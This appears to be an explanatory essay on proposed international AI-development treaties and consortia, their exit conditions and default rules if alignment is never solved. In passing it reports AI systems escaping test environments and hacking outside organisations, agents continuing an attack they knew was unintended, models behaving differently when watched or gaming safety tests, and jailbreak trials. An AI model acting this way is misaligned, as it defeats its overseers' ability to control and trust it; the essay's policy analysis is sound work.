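# Exclusive International AI Development If Alignment Is Never Solved

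## What an exclusive international AI project is, and what it waits for

An exclusive international AI project is a body that several states would govern together and that alone could develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated level. Its member states would bar everyone else from passing that level, including their own companies and agencies. The idea comes from researchers who expect a race between companies, or between the United States and China, to end in AI that nobody can control, and who would prefer one careful effort to many hurried ones. In most versions, the project must hold back from building more capable systems until researchers can show that those systems will do what people intend. Researchers may never manage this, and the plans offer much less for that case than for success.

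### Alignment, superintelligence and compute

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It is difficult because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, which adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress that nobody can explain with confidence why such a system made one choice and not another, or predict how it will act in circumstances unlike its training. Nor can anyone give it a better goal by editing the numbers by hand. They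 take failures at easier tasks as a warning. Despite developers' efforts, users still find wordings that get the best models past their restrictions, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, added in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare that such a system would also be faster and cheaper than the best humans. For treaty purposes, Scher and colleagues define it as any AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A system might meet this definition while still performing worse than human experts at many other tasks, and someone drafting a treaty has good reason to prefer this definition. Developers could reach either kind of superintelligence quickly if AI systems took over AI research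 and sped it up, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo thinks this has begun, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, but that no company has fully automated its research.

People disagree about how dangerous future AI is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of it causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of responses to one of the plans, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong but grants that people who do not expect superintelligence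 soon should oppose plans of this kind, because they have real drawbacks.

The plans restrain AI mainly through training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so a single H100 running at full speed would need about 128 years for that much arithmetic. Developers therefore need thousands of chips working together, which inspectors have some hope of finding. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, prefer compute to data or algorithms as a point of control because it is physical, regulators can detect it, and every kind of AI needs it.

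Compute is only a stand-in for capability, though, and a poor one over long periods. Algorithmic progress, the development of better methods, reduces the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. A fixed FLOP limit would therefore allow more capable AI every year. The plans need a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable any AI may be, and the FLOP limit has to fall over time to keep that ceiling constant.

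### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the plainest version of an exclusive project in "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a single person can. The consortium would run the only facility in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would cover everyone else. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size (the paper suggests 10^24 floating-point operations). Later, the members would add export controls and a directory of chips, so that nobody could assemble the hardware privately.

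Hausenloy and colleagues favor a monopoly over the less drastic option of inspecting the systems that companies build. They argue that inspecting a finished system may come too late, because a system can gain abilities rapidly during training. They want people to oversee training constantly and be able to abort a run at the first sign of danger, and they think that requires one central facility.

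Researchers in the consortium would start with models as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose limits they know in advance. They would move slowly to more capable models only after they had a provably safe one at that level. The first products would probably be narrow scientific ones, such as medical discoveries, which all members would share, and general-purpose systems would come later. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one secretive centre may do safety research less well than many groups with different ideas, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They set aside the question of whether states would ever agree to the moratorium. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, combines the same consortium with a global cap on training compute and mandatory safety evaluations.

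### A halt first, and perhaps a project later

Other designs start with the prohibition. A Narrow Path, a plan from 2024, has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that people cannot control, so that nobody builds superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from bringing the controls down. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists work on a way to measure intelligence, engineering methods that make AI safe by design, and eventually very powerful AI that remains under human control. Phase 2 cannot start until the prohibition and a stable system to enforce it are in place.

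Scher and colleagues work out a halt in more detail. Under their draft agreement, nobody, including governments, may train an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Because better methods would make the limit less effective, the parties also ban research that advances toward superintelligence. People could still use today's AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each would also hold a veto over the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

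They insist on a global agreement because smaller ones would gain little time. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In this draft, Scher and colleagues mention an international project only among the developments that might justify lifting the restrictions, where they list a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" next to a mature field of alignment research. The consortium of 2023 would have its exclusive right from the first day, whereas the MIRI draft gives nobody such a right until the danger has receded.

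### Many companies under one moving ceiling

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence forever, and wants to delay it until 2040 so the world is ready. The plan is a year-by-year story in which American leaders choose well and other governments behave as the group thinks they actually would. In that story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

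Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the plan's estimate) and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. From the early 2030s companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world gets access to the results.

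In the story, the two governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI matches the most gifted humans. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Nobody has grounds to trust them yet, so humans and AIs from rival companies monitor them, and safety depends on containing them. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs final authority over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

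Plan A gives no single project a monopoly and calls for AI to spread among companies and countries. But only the two governments have the right to move the ceiling, so if alignment fails, they face the same problem as the consortium.

The scenario also includes alternatives to the deal, including Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development. According to Mowshowitz, its writers sympathise with Plan S but do not recommend it, because they think such an agreement would be unstable and would struggle to win support. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. He expects humans who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and he thinks the best Plan A could do is produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

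### Where things stand

In the autumn of 2026 no exclusive international project exists, and no treaty limits the training of AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement was missing and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. Opinion inside the industry has shifted since then. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently the companies had basically intended to race, but that 1,000 of their employees had now signed a petition asking for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate on it internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition. In July, shortly before the interview, the public learned that AI systems from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate at home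 first, because that would make a deal with China easier to get. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%.

### If the proof never comes

Suppose that one of these plans takes effect, decades pass, and nobody can demonstrate alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues address this in one sentence, which says their laboratory would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs". They treat the wait as temporary, but they do not say how long it could last or when the members would conclude that the breakthrough is not coming. Meanwhile the ban on outsiders would have to continue. They also say that the compute threshold would have to come down as methods improve, so a long wait would extend the ban to ever smaller computers.

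A Narrow Path is less definite. Its Phase 1 aims for an oversight system that does not collapse over time, which suggests that controls would outlast the first 20 years, but the plan's summary contains no rule for what happens after that if the science is not ready.

Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing the question. They want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, however long that takes, but concede that this "may not be practical". They worry about a covert project to build AI above the limit, either in a country outside the agreement or with the backing of a government inside it. World leaders might then have to choose between the risk that the covert project succeeds and the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft leaves that choice to them.

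Plan A allows the pause of the mid-2030s to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, but much of the reasoning behind it is an argument against taking too long. Alexander points out that arms-control deals decay. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find could be used in a secret programme, which might reach a decisive lead in somewhat over a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve until a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI. He concludes that the parties should get what they want out of the deal within a decade or two.

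Alexander is relaxed about delay only after the handover to aligned AIs. If those AIs then advise that superintelligence needs to wait until 2100, he would give them until then. His position assumes that people have already aligned human-level AI, which they would have failed to do if alignment is never solved.

As written, the consortium plan, the MIRI draft and Plan A would all have the parties keep waiting for a solution, so the usual complaint that such plans assume one is a little unfair. The plans leave open whether the parties could keep waiting, and what they should do if they can't.

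One question is whether such a plan becomes permanent. Each design has a stated or implied exit condition, which permits the parties to relax or end the limits. If nobody can ever meet it, the outcome depends heavily on the default rule, which is what the plan does when its term ends and the parties have agreed on nothing. Another question is whether the plan forces a gamble. Members who expect a collapse (an unplanned end to the regime followed by a race) may come to prefer opening (allowing development above the ceiling) while they still have some say over how it happens. A third question is what members who decline to gamble would need in order to hold, which means keeping both the ceiling and the exclusive right in force for 50 or 100 years while methods get cheaper and governments change.

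## Deciding whether alignment is solved, unsolved or unsolvable

Suppose the members of an exclusive project have waited 20 years, and all they know for certain is that nobody has demonstrated alignment to every member's satisfaction. Alignment above the capability ceiling may be impossible, it may be possible but nobody has found out how to do it, or somebody may have a method that works but be unable to prove it to everyone who has a vote.

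Alignment may be impossible, undiscovered, or solved but unproven. These cases look alike from outside, but they call for different policies. If alignment is impossible, waiting longer will not bring the exit condition any closer, and the members have to choose between keeping development exclusive permanently and opening it despite the risk. If the method is undiscovered, researchers need time and money. If a method exists but is unproven, more alignment research would add little, and the members should work on shared tests and on access to one another's systems.

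The unproven method is the least discussed of the three, though rival states could easily end up with one. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves a further step once it is safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks states would find it hard to evaluate safety jointly and approve further development without also sharing algorithms and other secrets. For example, an American laboratory might have a sound safety argument that rests on details it will not show to China. An exclusive project would ease this difficulty because its members would jointly own one set of algorithms. They could still disagree about whose intentions the system should follow, and the Chinese government would probably not consider a system aligned if it reliably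 did what the American government wanted.

### Arguments that alignment is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticizes safety research for assuming that people can control highly capable AI. Computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before they spend years on it, but Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that such control is possible in principle. He examines the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the best achievable result is "Safer AI". He does not think partial safety is enough when extinction is possible.

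His point about the burden of proof is a good one, but his conclusion goes further than his argument. He writes elsewhere in the same paper that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. He picks the hardest version of the problem because solving it would also solve the easier ones, but failing to solve it leaves the easier ones open. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Members of a project with a capability ceiling care a great deal about the systems between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

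Yampolskiy also quotes the standard reply, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that people use "impossible" both for a proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that." After 20 years of failure, the members would hear many claims of the second kind.

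*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof that starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this for every program and input.

No harm checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which no procedure can do. A containment system that blocks a program whenever it would do harm has to include such a checker, so it cannot exist either.

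Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alignment and superintelligence are both such properties. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived, which is a problem for a treaty that bans one.

### Systems built to be checked

These theorems are about a checker that has to handle every possible program. Programmers have an easier task. No method can determine for every program whether it stops, but a programmer can easily write a program that counts to ten and then stops.

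Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But if engineers start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, every result is aligned too, and there are infinitely many such results. They also describe a filter that would work for any model certain to stop, in which a "judge" function checks each output before release and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. Agents are harder because they run a model in a loop and may never finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The 2025 journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of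 artificial intelligence alignment*.

As its proponents admit, halting makes alignment checkable in principle but does not make a system aligned. Most of the difficulty is now in writing the judge. A judge that stops a model from printing a number larger than one is easy to write, but a judge for a system that designs proteins or runs a power grid would have to predict what each output will do in the world. A comment on the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point about software in general. It argues that proving a program resists attack is feasible, but proving that it threatens nothing else requires somebody to write down all the ways the rest of the world could be harmed.

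One reply is that a superintelligence could be restricted enough to verify, since engineers already verify restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions would defeat the purpose, because people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, which means giving it the state of the world as input.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection to the reply. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that when systems rewrite themselves, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He also argues that a second AI cannot solve this by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself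 be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. In his account, a system can keep its safety certificate only if it has stopped changing its behaviour.

This is again a result about all possible systems. Gumbau Mezquita does not deny that developers could allow only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, but he objects that each such method sacrifices the system's freedom to change, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. A cautious international project might gladly accept that trade. It could forbid self-modification altogether and certify every new version from scratch.

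The dispute is therefore about how capable a system can be while people can still check it, and none of these theorems resolves that. *The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, at least lists being unable to find an aligned system and being unable to check one as separate barriers, two of its five.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees that worst-case theorems do not rule out success with restricted systems, but doubts that this helps much. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them, so alignment has no fixed target. Even a system that fails only once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times a day. AI systems that are each aligned can also produce bad results as a group.

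Großmann criticizes in particular MIRI's position that AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, because it assumes the problem can be solved once and for all. If Großmann is right, no laboratory result would ever satisfy an exit condition that only requires alignment to be "solved", and members could end up holding forever because the condition was badly drafted. They would do better to specify the class of systems, the permitted uses and the tolerable failure rate, and to have each approval expire unless renewed.

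### What the systems of 2026 show

Theory leaves the question open, so the members would have to look at how real systems behave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what it can do. On this view, a safety claim is a conjecture that must survive severe tests. If a system passes 99.9% of them, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the score.

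Much of the 2026 evidence that Großmann collects is discouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and called it a "misalignment incident". OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was not what their task intended but carried on. One explained that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Kale and colleagues found that agents are harder to monitor reliably when they know that someone is watching. Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained on Anthropic's ethical principles for Claude. These organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

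An experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues matters even more for an exit condition. After they trained models further on texts describing how safety evaluations work, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A good score may therefore be partly due to a model having learned what tests look like. That makes it harder to tell a method that works from one that only appears to, the distinction the members would most need to draw.

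Some evidence points the other way, though more of it concerns catching bad behaviour than preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report defences against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions on almost any subject, and say these defences are efficient enough for commercial products. Automated monitors that pass suspicious behaviour to human reviewers improve detection, although there are never enough reviewers. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps expose hidden misbehaviour, as long as developers do not train the model against the monitor, which can teach it to hide that misbehaviour.

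None of this suggests that alignment is impossible. Today's developers train models on samples of human approval and hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations. Many researchers already considered this method weak, and its failures are little evidence about methods that nobody has tried. But they make it less likely that a solution already exists and only needs to be proven.

### Proposed exit conditions

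In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote its conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. That wording is adequate for a petition, but a treaty would also have to specify who counts as a scientist, how broad the consensus must be and who announces that it exists.

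The MIRI draft is more specific, although Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. Their conditions include the monitored global project and mature research field mentioned earlier, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. The research field would need a track record of solving alignment problems over several years. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and other problems.

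The track record is the best idea on this list, because a long run of successes is harder to fake than a single result. But the halt's capability ceiling would limit researchers to weaker systems, so their record would show success only on the easier version of the task. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure.

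Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, systematically compares exit conditions for a hypothetical agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute. He judges each condition by four criteria, given here from most to least important in his ranking. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has passed, even when interested parties try to distort it. Preservation of sovereignty is how far states keep control of their own decisions, including a plausible way out. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell unambiguously that the condition holds. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. He expects the ranking to depend on what the signatories believe, with accuracy mattering more if they fear AI more.

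The condition that deals directly with safety research is the one he calls progress in preparedness. It covers alignment and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and also society's ability to withstand AI's effects. These are his ratings for it and for three related conditions:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
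| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body specifies the condition later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

Of the conditions Finke compares, he rates only progress in preparedness high on accuracy. Its low rating for precedent is understandable, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys states a goal whose achievement would end the treaty. The other ratings are one person's judgements, and at least one looks generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents medium accuracy, yet he calls it weak evidence because weak systems that behave well under the limits show little about strong systems without them.

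He would leave the test of preparedness to a new organisation, which would write it during a five-year term, with the parties' approval.

### How to game each condition

Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition is set for lifting the limits, whether or not the danger has passed. He also expects that others may spend resources to keep the limits in place after development has become safe. These might include a state that is behind in AI, or officials whose careers depend on the project. Both groups could exploit any of the conditions.

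A consensus of experts depends on who the experts are. Companies that want to open up AI development could hire and fund researchers until the balance of opinion shifts. A government that wants to keep development exclusive would need only a respectable minority of dissenters, since a "broad" consensus has no agreed size. Finke considers making the decision more definite by giving it to a standing council appointed by the signatories. The dispute would then be over who is appointed and what question the council has to answer. He suggests asking it to forecast the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. (He writes that the council would end the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it in place, which must be the wrong way round.) States could also reject the forecast because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council.

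A list of technical problems, like the prize problems that mathematicians publish, would leave less to opinion. Finke's leading example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's programme to extract readable algorithms from a neural network and formally prove that they meet a safety requirement. The parties would then argue about what the requirement should be. Those in favour of opening would propose a narrow one that their systems already meet, and those in favour of holding would ask for a proof that the system can do no harm anywhere, which nobody can write.

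Another possible test is whether skilled attackers can break a system's safeguards. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues (2025), who gave motivated testers a fixed amount of time to make a protected model produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of combined effort, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, though many had succeeded on some. In an open challenge that anyone could join, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whoever sets the number of hours and the rules of entry can largely decide the result. A company would want the test to end at 3,000 hours, and an opponent would want an open challenge with no end date, which almost any system would eventually fail.

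The test for interpretability might be whether researchers can explain a model's outputs using a complete set of intelligible features, the concepts that make up its computation. Nobody has agreed on a precise version of this test. A party could ask researchers to explain 90% of the model's behaviour or 99.999%, and either threshold can sound reasonable.

The MIRI track record is open to similar disputes over which problems count. Developers could accumulate successes on easy problems. Governments that want to hold off on development could use the treaty's research restrictions to deny alignment researchers access to the models they need, then cite the short track record as a reason to keep waiting.

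A condition based on the number of incidents is the easiest to sabotage, because anyone who wants to keep development exclusive can cause an incident, as Finke notes. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A company that wants to end the exclusivity could blame its incidents on users, since liability is often unclear.

The members also could not rely on the condition that a global project exists if the terms require a particular state to take part, because that state could keep the limits in force by staying out. Conversely, governments could set up a project in name only and claim the benefit at once.

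No wording will remove these incentives. It would help if the members fixed the test before anyone knew the results, as Großmann recommends for judgements of alignment in general, and had different bodies write, run and judge it. Finke encourages AI companies to develop their current release requirements into exit conditions. The companies have the most practical experience, but they also have the most to gain from opening, and this would let them write the first draft.

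### Learning from failure

If the tests keep returning the answer "not yet", the years of failure are themselves evidence. An invented example shows how strong it might be. Suppose the members begin with a 70% belief that alignment is solvable. Suppose also that, if it is, researchers have the same chance of finding the solution in every year of work, and need 15 years on average. The chance that they would still have nothing after t years, in a world where a solution exists, is then e^(−t/15). Bayes' rule gives the chance that alignment is solvable after t years without success:

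P(solvable) = 0.7 × e^(−t/15) / (0.7 × e^(−t/15) + 0.3)

After 20 years, e^(−20/15) is about 0.26, so the top line is about 0.185 and the bottom line about 0.485. The result is 38%.

| Years without success | Chance that alignment is solvable | Chance of a solution in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 34% |
| 10 | 55% | 27% |
| 20 | 38% | 19% |
| 40 | 14% | 7% |

The members would pass even odds after just under 13 years. By year 40 they would have little reason to expect a solution in any particular decade, though a 7% chance would still justify a research budget.

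The members observe only that no demonstration has been accepted, so "solvable" in this formula has to mean solvable and provable to all of them. The other 30% includes both worlds where alignment is impossible and worlds where a good method exists but some member will never accept it. After 40 years, the combined probability of these worlds is 86%, and the formula cannot show how much of that belongs to each kind. To find out, the members would have to look at why each candidate method failed. The problem is technical if every method breaks under attack, and political if one method survives every attack but the same two governments always vote against it.

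The result also depends heavily on the 15-year average, and nobody knows the true figure. Suppose the members split their 70% equally between a problem that takes 15 years on average and one that takes 50. After 40 years without success, the chance that alignment is solvable would be 38% rather than 14%, and nearly all of it would come from the 50-year case. Members who are unsure at the start how hard the problem is should therefore lose hope much more slowly. Scher and colleagues ask governments to prepare for a long halt because experts disagree so widely about how hard the problem is, and the same disagreement is a reason not to declare it unsolvable in year 20.

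As a solution to alignment becomes less likely, the members can expect to gain less from waiting, but this is not an argument for opening AI development. Opening it wrongly would do as much harm as before, and a long failure to find a solution would, if anything, make success without a proof look less likely.

### What could change the odds

This example should measure time by how much alignment research is done. If AI tools doubled the pace of research, 20 years of failure would count as 40, and the chance that alignment is solvable would be 14%. If the treaty's restrictions halved the pace, 20 years would count as 10, and the chance would still be 55%. Members should therefore check how much research people did before drawing any conclusion from the years that have passed. They learn little from a halt in which alignment researchers have no money or no access to capable models.

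AI systems under the ceiling could do much of this work. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research would help a lot, because human researchers are too few and too slow, and Scher and colleagues note that it is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team. They allow that this approach might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or humans would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. A fixed ceiling reduces the danger but may also limit how much the systems can help. If the systems below the ceiling have done all they can and the problem remains, the members will face pressure to raise the ceiling to finish the research.

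Forty years of failure with today's neural networks would be weak evidence about a new way of building AI, such as the architectures Melo and colleagues have in mind, which engineers would assemble from proven parts. Members who adopted a promising new approach could reasonably discount much of that record when estimating whether alignment can be solved. The MIRI draft could make adopting one difficult, because its research restrictions may expand to other paradigms that look likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues worry that such paradigms would need far less computing power, which would weaken a treaty based on chips. A new approach could therefore offer a way out of the halt while also undermining it. The project would need a licence to study such methods under guard, with a rule about which results it may publish.

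Human intelligence enhancement is the slowest route, but enhanced researchers would not need aligning, and a ceiling on AI would not limit them. Advocates put most of their hope in selecting or editing embryos, which they think could produce large gains within one generation. Brain implants and gene editing in adults look more speculative. No one has yet produced large gains in people, and the ethical and political objections would be serious.

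The delay matters as much as the size of the gain. Children conceived in the first year of an agreement would begin research about 25 years later. By then, on the figures above, the chance that alignment is solvable would have fallen to 31%. The chance of a solution in the following decade would be 15% at the old pace of research, or 26% if the new researchers tripled that pace. An agreement that lapsed after 20 years would end before any of these children had started work.

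## What happens when the term runs out: continuation or lapse by default

Some fixed-term treaties continue past their end date until the members vote to stop, and others lapse unless the members vote to continue. This default matters mainly when members disagree, because members who agree can extend or end the treaty either way. If a 20-year term ends without a proof of alignment, the members will probably disagree about what to do next.

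A plan's default rule depends on who has to agree, to what, by when, and what happens if they don't. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, shows why it matters who has to agree. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until the end of 1936 and let it continue after that, but any one of the five could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Although the treaty was written to continue by default, it could last past 1936 only as long as all five governments wanted it.

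An exclusive project has at least two features that can continue or lapse, the capability ceiling and the project's monopoly, and a careful draft would give each its own rule. If only the monopoly lapsed, companies could return to AI development but would have to stay under the ceiling. If only the ceiling lapsed, the project could build systems of any capability while everyone else remained barred.

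### Plans that continue until the members vote to stop

The MIRI draft treaty continues by default. Article XV makes it "of unlimited duration", and under Article III the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can change the limits only by consensus, so they stay in place if the two disagree. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it protects the halt from short-term pressure to loosen it. The Council must hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties, but the conference only assesses how the agreement is working. The other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council is free to ignore.

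The consensus rule also makes the limits hard to tighten as methods improve. The head of the technical body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the Council were deadlocked for ten years while methods improved at the historical rate of three times a year, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that took about 6 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. If the draft's ban on research held progress to 1.2 times a year, the effective limit would still rise by a factor of six over the ten years without a vote.

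The limits stay in force by default, but the Council has to agree on the budget, on each challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and, every four or eight years, on a new head for the technical body. Article III has no provision for carrying over the old budget or keeping the old head in office. A government that wanted to end the halt could therefore leave it in force and decline to fund it. Drafters could close this gap by keeping the last budget and appointments in place until the Council replaces them, and by lowering the FLOP limit each year on a schedule that only a consensus could stop.

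In one case the draft allows a change by default. The technical body can authorise training above the limit for uses its head considers safe, such as medical technology, and the permission stands unless a Council member vetoes it. Development could begin to open up this way, through a series of exceptions that each seemed too small to oppose.

The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would also continue by default, since it would stop building and wait. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty against dangerous training runs, proposes banning them permanently if alignment is never solved. The MIRI draft would have the same effect without anyone having to declare the problem unsolvable, because its limits stay in place as long as the required demonstration is missing.

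Some researchers think people should never build AI above a certain level, and an agreement on that basis would need no exit condition. Finke cites the United Nations Charter as an example of a treaty without a termination clause. He rates this design low on preserving sovereignty and medium on accuracy, since the limits could outlast the danger.

### A plan that lapses unless the members agree

Finke recommends the opposite default for his hypothetical agreement between the NATO states and China, which would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit, and the parties would have to accept them. If they had not agreed on conditions by the end of year five, the agreement would terminate unless they agreed to extend it by two years. Finke does not explain what would happen if they were still deadlocked in year seven, but he provides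 for only one extension, so the limits would presumably end.

The parties would have five years to agree on what counts as safe enough, but they would not have to solve alignment in that time. Once they agreed, the next phase would begin. Finke sets no end date for it, and the limit would rise only when somebody met the conditions. His plan therefore lapses by default if the parties never agree on an exit condition and continues by default once they do. A government that wanted the limit to end would do best to reject every proposed condition, while one that wanted to keep it forever would propose a condition that sounds reasonable but that nobody can meet.

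Agreement could be hard to reach simply because so many governments would have to accept the same text. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 18%. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen subset of signatories could decide for everyone. That would make renewal much easier, but the governments left out would give up their say over both the conditions and the default.

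Finke took the two-stage structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members promised to cooperate on research and left binding limits for later. Ozone loss was slow enough to allow this, but AI moves much faster, so he would impose the limits immediately and leave only the exit condition for later. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, since it can expire whether or not the danger has passed.

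### Dates that are not terms

The numbers in the best-known plans are not expiry dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is named for the year superintelligence arrives in its story, but nothing in the plan expires then, and the pause may continue past that year. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which is how long Kokotajlo expects the work to take.

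A Narrow Path sets 20 years as a minimum, and its summary doesn't specify what happens after that. A treaty based on it might include a clause ending the controls after 20 years, or it might leave the duration out, and the political slogan would be the same either way.

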